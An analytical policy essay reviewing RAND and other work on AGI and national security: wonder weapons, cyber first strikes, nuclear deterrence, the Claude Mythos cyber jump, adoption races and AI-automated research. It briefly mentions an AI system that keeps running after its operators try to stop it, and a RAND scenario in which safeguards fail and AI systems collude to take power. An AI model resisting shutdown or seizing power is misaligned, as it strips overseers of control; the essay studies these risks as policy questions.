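Some critics think AGI is the wrong concept to organize policy around. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls it a contested term and urges officials to be doubly suspicious when companies champion policies built on it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI and gives governments an excuse not to act.

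RAND replies on the web page of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI that its research "moves beyond definitional disagreements" to consider real-world implications. Mitre and Predd also concede that the threshold for AGI is unknown and may be unknowable. They expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies, militaries and societies whether or not companies have crossed that threshold.

This is a good reply for the five problems, because officials can ask whether an AI system could guide a novice through making a virus, or keep running after its operators try to stop it, without deciding whether it counts as AGI. Experts at a January 2026 meeting reached a similar view, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group. They thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk and preferred to look for specific capabilities,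 such as automating much of research and development or working autonomously for long periods.

The vagueness causes more problems when a policy depends on AGI having arrived. Both a crash project to "acquire" AGI and a plan for when a rival acquires it require some way to tell whether AGI has been achieved. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor observable. Players in the Two Moonshots games ran into this difficulty when they had to judge whether an American company's claims about its AI were true before deciding whether to support it.

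AI Now's complaint is harder to answer, because Mitre and Predd ask how the US should respond if AGI emerges but not whether anyone should be building it. A reader who thinks governments can and should stop AGI would find reasons for doing so in the list, but little help with how to do it.

### The missing probabilities

Mitre and Predd do not say how likely each problem is or which is worst. Officials can still use the list to rule out a strategy that is worse than an alternative on some problems and better on none. But often one strategy is better on wonder weapons and another is better on instability. To choose between them, officials need to know how much weight to give each problem.

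As an invented example, suppose a crash project would cut the chance of a rival getting a wonder weapon first from 10 percent to 5 percent, but raise the chance of a war over AI from 2 percent to 5 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project is worthwhile because it removes five percentage points of risk and adds three. If the war would be twice as bad, the three added points count as six, and the project is a mistake. Two officials could therefore agree on every score in the table above and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be.

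The closest RAND came to a reply was in July 2025, when Matan Chorev and Predd argued that no one can know for certain how AI will develop or transform national security, so policymakers should debate the merits of competing strategies. That advice is sensible, but it does not justify leaving out probabilities, since people routinely estimate the odds of uncertain events. Rough ranges would have shown readers whether Mitre and Predd consider a wonder weapon a remote possibility or a serious prospect.

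A better defense of leaving out numbers is that in early 2025 they would have been little more than guesses, and readers might have argued about them instead of the problems. People with very different fears can also use an unranked list, and it makes someone who cares only about China consider bioterrorism too. These are good reasons to start without a ranking, but a government with a limited budget ranks the problems whenever it funds one remedy over another, whether or not it admits it. Later RAND papers go further and compare whole strategies across different futures.

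### Unemployment and concentrated power

The five problems are mostly about threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems. They do not include mass unemployment or the possibility that AI gives a few people at home far too much power. Mitre's testimony leaves a little room for domestic harms, because he says the states that gain influence will be those best able to exploit and manage the shifts AGI causes. An official could still score a strategy on all five problems without considering what happens to American workers.

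RAND has since studied these harms separately. RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that a country's success in the AI era may depend more on AI's social effects than on the technological race, according to a RAND podcast. A July 2026 RAND paper makes the related point that the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption to society.

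The most direct evidence is a November 2026 report by Sytsma and three colleagues on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games included people from business and civil society as well as the government officials who usually dominate discussions of AGI and national security. There were two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about how businesses and civil society respond to AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly, and that existing safety nets might be inadequate. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

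As with RAND's other games, these warnings are evidence about preparedness, not a forecast. Almost every group raised the concern about safety nets, across more than a year of games, so it is unlikely to reflect the views of only a few players.

Two days after that report, RAND published *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief on what job losses would do to the federal budget. Wenger points out that taxes on labor provide two-thirds of federal revenue, so if they fell by 10 percent, total revenue would fall by almost 7 percent unless the government collected more from other sources, such as company profits. Revenue would fall just as more people needed unemployment benefits. Defense and biosecurity would have to share what was left with these benefits, so mass unemployment could weaken the country's response to all five problems.

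RAND has said less about concentrated power. Sytsma and colleagues mention that AGI could concentrate power, but they focus on the economy. Others outside RAND treat the problem as more central to national security. A Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists global tyranny and AI displacing humans from decision making among its risks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns that even if America won the race safely, it could become an autocracy through a coup, a sophisticated hack or a single corrupt official.

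This omission makes the crash project look better than it should in the comparison of strategies. If the scoring table had a column for concentrated power, the crash project would do badly, because it would put the country's most powerful technology under the control of a few officials. Open release would do well, and export controls would make little difference. In March 2026, Predd and colleagues came closer to addressing concentrated power when they made it a condition of benefiting from AI that humans "retain meaningful agency". That condition would rule out a future in which AI systems make all the important decisions, but it might still allow one in which a handful of people make them.

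## Wonder weapons and first-mover advantage

Wonder weapons give a government the strongest reason to race for AGI among Mitre and Predd's five problems. If the first country to build AGI gets a weapon that no other country can counter, coming second could leave a country defenseless, so almost any risk taken to come first looks worthwhile. A short lead in AI is worth much less if such a weapon is unlikely.

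Other writers name possible wonder weapons beyond Mitre's cyber example. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which draws partly on Mitre and Predd, lists new weapons of mass destruction and huge, tightly coordinated drone swarms. In the 2025 collection from Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that AGI's advocates also expect defenses that would stop a large nuclear attack and tools that could manipulate a rival's political system.

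Mitre and Predd concede that there is no known technical route from present AI to a wonder weapon. Mitre advised the Senate that the military should look for possible routes, which also implies that nobody has found one.

### The four premises

The wonder-weapon argument for racing needs four premises, though Mitre and Predd do not set them out this way:

1. AGI produces a new military capability suddenly, so rivals get little warning.
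2. The capability is decisive, meaning that it settles a major conflict and does not just help one side fight better.
3. Rivals cannot copy or counter it in time.
4. The owner can use its lead to get something it wants at a cost it will accept.

The argument fails unless all of these conditions hold. Rivals who see a capability coming can prepare for it. A weapon that is useful but not decisive is an ordinary military improvement, and one that rivals soon copy gives only a brief advantage. A country that is afraid to use the weapon gains little from having it. Even without a wonder weapon, a country may want AGI early for other reasons, such as the slower gains from adopting it widely.

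If someone gives each of the four premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 24 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. Even 6 percent would matter if the result were domination by a rival, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a serious risk of war or of losing control of AI.

Some models of the race assume the premises from the start. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike succeeds with probability p and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction worth D. Attacking also has a fixed cost, I. Waiting is worth roughly zero, so a strike makes sense only if the prize is worth at least:

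V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

With I = 1 and D = 100, for example, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike if the chance of success, p, is 90 percent, 102 if it is 50 percent and 910 if it is 10 percent. Forces that can survive an attack keep p low, which makes striking irrational for almost any prize.

For the AGI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser can't retaliate. Without the threat of retaliation, there is much less reason to hold back. The model is useful for showing what would follow from a wonder weapon, but not for judging whether to expect one.

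### A cyber strike that prevents retaliation

The "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the Senate is narrower than a splendid first strike in nuclear strategy, because it would disable only the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberstrike. The victim would still have its other armed forces, including any nuclear weapons.

Suppose country A has an AI that can find holes in almost any network, and wants to stop country B from retaliating in cyberspace. To retaliate, B would rely on its operators, the tools they have prepared and any secret access they already have to A's networks. A would have to find nearly all of this, including tools that B keeps offline, and disable it at about the same time, because B could use whatever was left. A would also have to stop B from rebuilding, even though the people who made the first tools would still be there. The easiest task for A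 would be removing B's access to its networks, since A can inspect its own computers freely.

If all this worked, A could attack B's computer systems without fearing a cyberattack in return. Mitre said such an advantage could disrupt the military balance in key regions, create proliferation risks and speed up the race, but he did not say it would let A dictate terms to a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals but nuclear deterrence still works, from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state also overturns the nuclear balance and has all others at its mercy. In Mitre's example, A gains at most subnuclear dominance, but making almost any sacrifice to win the race makes sense only if the winner could gain a monopoly.

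Past cyberattacks give little support to the idea that one could be decisive. In a RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer points out that states have almost always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to make cyberattacks significantly more powerful as strategic weapons, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. But a splendid strike, one that leaves the target unable to retaliate, depends above all on predictable effects. If the attacker is wrong about even a few of the target's networks, the target can still retaliate.

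### What Claude Mythos showed about sudden jumps

Anthropic's announcement of the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the best test so far of whether a dangerous AI capability can arrive suddenly. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave it to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

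Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about 15 hacking tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measured how well a model could exploit flaws, and Epoch AI found a clear leap in that ability.

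The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so much of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

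The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked these abilities since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it also described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, and the other models in the comparison never completed it.

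The institute also revised its estimate of how quickly AI's cyber abilities were doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that rate, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to an earlier notable jump, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

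These results support a modest version of the first premise. A private company surprised governments, but only by months, and anyone following the tests expected rapid progress. Each month of lead matters more when progress is faster, however. On the institute's measure, a seven-month lead would make a model about 1.8 times as capable as its rival if abilities double every eight months, and about 2.8 times if they double every 4.7 months. If AI research speeds up further, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

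The evidence for a decisive strike is much weaker. These tests used simulated networks, known flaws or widely available software. None measured whether a model could disable a hostile military's cyber forces all at once while that military fought back. In May, early users still had to direct the models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The same month, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early alarm looked exaggerated. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, and AI has continued to advance, so the spring results are a better guide to the size of one jump than to what AI can do now.

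Project Glasswing also points to a difficulty for any government that wants a cyber wonder weapon. Countries run much of the same software. If American companies use AI to find and repair flaws, they also protect Chinese users who install the updates. A government planning a surprise attack would have to keep the flaws secret, leaving its own citizens exposed to anyone else who found them.

### How quickly rivals could catch up

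Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a lead of a few months is decisive only if a small difference between AI systems produces a huge difference in power. They imagine AI advancing through a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage even over a rival just one level behind. If the leader must be several levels ahead, it has to keep extending its lead while rivals try to steal its models or sabotage its work.

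In the collection from Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage, and then try to put the technology to better use.

Mythos Preview gave Anthropic only a short lead. Axios cited outside tests suggesting that a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity was as good at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview clearly ahead of the standard GPT-5.5, and explained that some comparisons had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. But even Epoch's figures put the gap at only about four months.

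Less restricted models were improving too. In late June, 11 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities away from malicious users.

The best reply is that a few months could be enough if the owner struck at once, because a victim that copied the weapon later would still have suffered the damage. How much time the owner needs depends on the weapon. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until someone builds factories, makes the drones and trains people to use them. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, expects delays like these between almost any AGI idea and its military use. Software needs far less time, so the cyber weapon Mitre chose is the kind that best fits the first premise.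 But the effects of a cyberattack are easier to reverse than those of bombs, so a sudden cyber weapon may not be decisive.

### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

A state with a perfect cyber weapon would still have to deal with its victim's nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call the ability to retaliate after a first strike the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. Political scientist Fearon argues in a chapter of the collection from Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to remove this ability.

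Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so large and rich countries could usually overpower small and poor ones. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7 percent of the US population and 2 percent of China's, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon compares an old-fashioned war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AGI that doubled a country's wealth or made its army far better would not change the auction much.

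To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly everything they fired. Fearon thinks a disarming strike would be too complex, because the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned.

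For example, if a strike has 100 independent steps and each works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them work is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it is about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Aiming several weapons at each target could improve these odds by guarding against mechanical failures, but it would not help against bad information, because every weapon would miss a submarine that is not where the attacker expects.

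Fearon also points out that nobody can realistically test such a strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run, but a first strike on a particular enemy happens once. AGI could produce better simulations, but leaders would have trouble telling a good simulation from a misleading one. They might therefore judge a strike too risky to order even if it was certain to work.

The defender has many countermeasures, some of them cheap. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and choose routes or targets at random, because even a superintelligent AI can't predict a random choice it cannot observe. If missile defenses improve, the defender can use missiles that change course, or deliver bombs by other means. Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to travel long distances by itself.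 Russia appears to have developed Poseidon partly because it feared American missile defenses.

Fearon argues that cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would not solve the attacker's problem either. Their effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with conventional or nuclear strikes, or overthrow the target's government. He concludes that neither wonder weapons nor shifts in national power are likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. He is more worried about individuals and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction.

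### The strongest replies to Fearon

Fearon concludes that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", which is firmer than his evidence supports. For most of the chapter, he argues only that repeal is unlikely when the enemy's nuclear forces are well prepared. He makes an exception for an AGI that could control people's minds, but he won't build policy on such powers, because once we assume AGI can do anything that physics permits, no defense is possible. Racing would also make little sense in that case, he adds, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with the result. This is a good argument against citing such powers as a reason to race, but it does not show that AGI will lack them.

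An attacker may not need a perfect strike or a perfect defense. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that AI could make surveillance satellites, space-based missile defenses and precise weapons cheap enough to use together. If the target has 300 warheads, for example, a strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 15, and a defense that stops 90 percent of those lets one or two through. Together, the strike and the defense reduce the attacker's likely damage from national destruction to the loss of one or two cities.

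That would still deter most leaders, especially if they were unsure of the percentages. Such a system would also be hard to hide. Rivals would see the satellites and interceptors going into orbit and could build more warheads or find other ways to deliver them, so the most technically plausible decisive weapon would give its owner a less sudden advantage.

Speed is a more serious difficulty for Fearon's argument, since a countermeasure helps only if it arrives in time. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the United States' 12 planned Columbia-class submarines is deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. Because governments plan and buy submarines over decades, they could be stuck with a fleet designed to evade outdated detection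 methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) likewise argues that a large enough lead in AI could threaten deterrence.

Some countermeasures, such as decoys, take much less time than building a new submarine. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. His case still assumes that governments will notice the threat and react fast enough. That assumption is partly political, so he can't establish it with his points about physics and complexity alone.

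RAND's research on AI and nuclear deterrence gives some support to both sides. A RAND report based on workshops with experts in nuclear security and AI found that AI could rapidly improve one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons (Government Executive, 2018). Even modest progress might lead the threatened country to consider building more weapons or striking first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified.

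Edward Geist, who has also written for RAND on the limits of superintelligence, is closer to Fearon. In a 2023 book that Fearon cites, Geist argues that combining sensor data well enough to track all of an enemy's weapons may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. A strike could still succeed, because the attacker needs only a good enough answer on one particular day, and a problem that is intractable in general can have easy cases. But the defender can use decoys to make its own case hard, and AI could help with that too. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) includes deception among the things the US military should use AI to improve.

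### What a lead could still achieve

Overall, Fearon makes the stronger argument about strategic monopoly. He is less confident about subnuclear dominance, accepting that the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might seize or hold territory that a nuclear power cares about but would not risk its cities for. He cites the precedent of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

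Fearon's most worrying example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China were first to get AI that greatly improved its targeting, it might disable US forces in the region at the start of the invasion. Fearon also considers a country that could remove every enemy intrusion from its own networks while shutting down the enemy's command systems. He says this could greatly strengthen the country's conventional forces, at least for a time, but he doesn't know whether it is realistic. This capability is close to Mitre's "splendid cyber strike", so Fearon and Mitre disagree more about how much a country should risk to get it first than about the weapon itself.

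If both sides had such tools, the effect might be calming. Each would have less confidence in a complicated attack because the other might already have broken into its systems. Fearon also guesses that better targeting would favor defenders on land, since attackers have to cross open ground.

The fourth premise, that the owner can use its lead, is also doubtful for the United States. A private company developed Mythos Preview and decided who could have it. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by an American lab. Before rivals caught up, the government would have to obtain the system, turn it into a weapon, convince itself that the weapon would work, and decide to use it, possibly against a country that had not attacked. China's more centralized control of AI might make some of these steps easier, although its leaders would have the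 same trouble testing the weapon.

There are cheaper ways to prepare for a wonder weapon than trying to build one first. Fearon recommends investing now in redundant communications and secure control systems, and making US missiles in the Western Pacific harder to destroy. These measures would help against weapons China already has and would still be useful if China reached AGI first.

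## Shifts in national power

Mitre and Predd's second problem is that the countries that adopt AGI best would gradually gain influence, even if they were not the first to build it. This shift would not require a sudden, decisive weapon.

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist and former Pentagon official whose research Mitre cited to the Senate. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says AI could add to a country's power in two ways. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine gave armies new kinds of equipment, and they also made economies richer, so countries could afford stronger militaries. Horowitz expects AI to do both, and thinks it is a mistake to look for AI's equivalent of the stealth bomber.

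OpenAI's paper on international security cites an older precedent, the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for finding longitude at sea. It began as an aid to trade but transformed naval warfare, and countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them.

### Why adoption can matter more than invention

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that a military innovation's effect on world politics depends on how much money and organizational capital states need to adopt it. Organizational capital is roughly an institution's ability to change how it works. An expensive innovation favors rich states, but even a rich state can fail to adopt one that demands new training, careers and habits of command.

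Horowitz's example of such a failure is the Soviet navy, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Al Jundi's review of Horowitz's book. The Soviet Union had the money and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it could not build an aircraft carrier to match the American ones, partly because of the organizational demands of running a dominant navy.

Horowitz worries that the United States could have similar trouble with AI. American companies may make the breakthroughs while old bureaucracies, the budget process and the relationship between the president and Congress keep the government from using them well. China might reach the same technology later but adopt it faster.

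Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the economic version of the argument. Cotton was the fast-growing new industry of Britain's industrial revolution, but Ding told ChinaTalk that Britain rose because machine-making and mechanization spread gradually through its whole economy. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he says that electricity took four decades after the first dynamo to raise American productivity, because the gains required complementary inventions such as steam turbines.

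These cases show that inventing a technology, or knowing how it works, is not enough to make a country more powerful. They are weaker evidence that being first to AGI will not matter, because rivals could study and copy carriers, machine tools and power stations over many years, and none of those technologies could design its own successor.

### The three military balances

Mitre told the Senate that widespread military use of AGI could upset three balances, which he called building blocks of military competition.

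AI can search satellite images for tanks far faster than human analysts can. Horowitz suggests that it might also lead to better ways of detecting submarines, which would help finders, or to materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, which would help hiders. It is therefore hard to say in advance which side AI will favor.

For decades, the Pentagon has preferred a few excellent weapons to many cheap ones. An F-35 fighter costs around $80 million, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*. AI weakens the case for this preference by making cheap weapons accurate, a combination Horowitz calls "precise mass".

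Shashank Joshi, defense editor of the Economist, told ChinaTalk that elite drone pilots in Ukraine hit their targets up to 70 to 75 percent of the time, but average pilots only 15 to 20 percent, partly because jamming cuts the signal. When AI steers the drone over the last stretch, the hit rate rises above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. At these rates, an average pilot needs five to seven drones per hit, compared with fewer than 1.3 with AI guidance.

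**Centralized and decentralized command.** AI can combine phone records, radar and satellite images into one picture of the battlefield, which would help a headquarters direct a whole campaign. But if an enemy jams communications, the headquarters can't direct the units it can't reach, and the advantage goes to forces whose junior officers or weapons can act without waiting for orders.

Burdette and colleagues at RAND examined these balances in January 2026 and added a fourth, between attack and defense in cyberspace. They suggest that the US military should use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. They also warn that the military might have to change important aspects of how it operates. On Horowitz's theory, those changes would be the hardest part. A military has more to give up if it has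 built its budgets and careers around a small number of expensive aircraft.

### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight scenarios in which AGI could redistribute power. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify which could fail, and choose signposts that would give early warning. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and they chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

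The team then interviewed 26 people, including AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, for about an hour each. The team showed them four early scenarios and later developed these into the final eight, so the interviews did not test the final set. Most interviewees were AI experts, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have tilted the scenarios toward technical factors.

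Several countries or companies race closely to build AGI in the first four futures below, while one actor leads in the other four. The last column lists an assumption that strongly affects each outcome.

| Scenario | Development | Outcome | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Decentralized | The US gains | Defenses keep up with attacks, and the US and its allies adopt AGI quickly |
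| Cold War 2 | Decentralized | US rivals gain | AGI stays expensive, and China matches the US |
| The Wild Frontier | Decentralized | The US and its rivals both lose power | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | Decentralized | A treaty restricts development, though both powers cheat | An accident frightens governments early enough |
| The New '90s | Centralized | The US gains | AGI favors attackers, so Washington takes control and keeps rivals out |
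| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralized | China gains | AGI suits authoritarian governments |
| The AGI Coup | Centralized | AI systems take power | Safeguards fail and AI systems work together |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralized | Conflict halts development | China fears permanent decline |

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the centralization of AGI development is perhaps the most crucial factor. Centralized development favors established powers with large resources, and could give either the US or a rival a significant advantage. Decentralized development could lead countries to govern AGI together, or could destabilize them by strengthening criminals and other groups. Governments can influence which path development takes through export controls, research funding and rules on who may build AI.

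The evidence for this conclusion comes from the interviews, in which experts regularly called centralization critical, though not the only thing that mattered. The scenarios cannot support it, because the team paired both centralized and decentralized development with every kind of outcome. The US gains in one centralized future and one decentralized future, and so do its rivals.

Adoption of AGI explains much of the shift in power in several of these futures. In the coalition scenario, many countries build AGI, but American companies, universities and defense organizations put it to use quickly. In The New '90s, foreign rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in applying it. In Authoritarian Advantage, China prevails because it leads in commercial use and offers other countries surveillance technology and infrastructure.

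Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether technical leadership would give the US a geopolitical advantage. A fast follower might get the same benefits, unless it lacked the computing power to catch up.

### The diffusion marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that the United States should prepare for a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete for decades to spread AI throughout their economies, with no obvious finish line. Ding thinks the country is instead preparing for a sprint, which many people in national security circles expect one country to win within a few years by building AGI.

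The two races call for different measures of success. For the sprint, the measure is what Ding calls innovation capacity, which covers research spending, leading universities and the best AI companies. For the other race, it is diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread breakthroughs from those institutions to small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

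The choice of measure affects who seems to be winning. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower if judged by diffusion instead of innovation. However, Ding also told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan correctly identified slow adoption as the main bottleneck, but that overall the administration has done much more to damage American diffusion than to help it.

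In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) treats AGI as the end of a sprint and the start of a marathon, in which countries collect benefits year after year, minus the losses from AI accidents and misuse. A country that manages these risks better could therefore overtake one that started sooner.

As an invented example, suppose the first country to get AGI gains 10 units of benefit a year and loses 4 to accidents. A second country gets AGI two years later, also gains 10 a year, and loses 2. Eight years after the first country started, each has a net total of 48 units, and from then on the second country is ahead.

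Some early evidence suggests the costs could be significant. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing AI agents. But the example works only because the first country's yearly benefit stays the same. If that country could invest its early gains in ever better AI, the second might never catch up.

### Kahl and Mitre's five races

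In July 2025, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, published *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, which divides the contest with China into five races. Their *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* summarizes the races and what the US should do about each.

| Race | The US position | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, including the race to AGI | A fragile lead, with the best Chinese models only months behind | Computing power, talent, energy, export controls and secure labs |
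| Use in national security | Slow purchasing, and agencies without early access to the latest models | Joint development with AI companies |
| Use in the economy | Strong in software, but behind China in manufacturing | Support for AI and robotics in industry, and help for displaced workers |
| Global infrastructure | Investment goes mainly to rich partners, leaving poorer countries to China | Finance for digital infrastructure in developing countries |
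| The race to the bottom on safety | Both countries have reasons to cut corners | Crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China |

Kahl and Mitre think the US might win the race to AGI and still lose the broader contest. They argue that as the best models become easier to get, the first-mover advantage "may not prove decisive", and whoever uses AI most effectively will win.

They are more worried than Ding was in 2023 about China's ability to adopt technology. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is a pioneer of automated "dark factories", which run around the clock without workers inside. Ding's assessment and theirs are two years apart and measure different things. A country can have advanced factories while most of its small businesses barely use AI, so robots alone don't show that China is ahead in diffusion overall.

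US and Chinese spending suggests different priorities. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years. Brookings finds that Chinese policymakers and companies are more focused on making models efficient and getting people to use them. War on the Rocks likewise reports little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat.

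Kahl expects neither the US nor China to win the AI race outright. In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, excerpted by QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he describes an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity, in which the US leads in the most advanced AI services and China leads in spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines and factories.

Dividing the contest into five races makes it harder to mistake a lead in one for a lead in all of them. When the races conflict, officials still have to judge which matters more. Selling advanced chips to China, for example, earns money for American companies and may help keep American technology the global standard, but it also gives Chinese labs more computing power.

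### What if AI automates its own research?

The main objection is that AGI, unlike electricity, could do the research that produces its successor. Each improvement would speed up the next, in what some in the industry call an intelligence explosion. A small lead could then grow so quickly that it would not matter how well the follower used its older AI.

Suppose two countries make the same progress in AI, one six months behind the other. If AI's capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose AI speeds up research so that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The leader's AI is then twice as capable as its rival's after 18 months and nearly five times as capable after 22.5 months.

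Wider adoption can only partly offset a lag in AI capability. Suppose a country's benefit is the capability of its AI multiplied by the share of work it uses AI for, and that the leader uses AI for 10 percent of its work while the follower uses it for 40 percent. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the follower gets almost three times as much benefit as the leader. If progress accelerates, the leader has overtaken the follower by month 22.5. The follower can't use AI for more than 100 percent of its work, but there is no known similar limit on AI capability.

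Automation could also undermine Kahl and Mitre's expectation that the best models will become easier to get. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might keep its best model for its own research instead of selling access.

As of December 2026, part of the feedback loop exists, since AI already does some of the research at the leading AI companies. The work that still requires people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast, or five times as fast if AI did 80 percent. Progress could explode only if AI did almost everything, including choosing what to study and judging the results.

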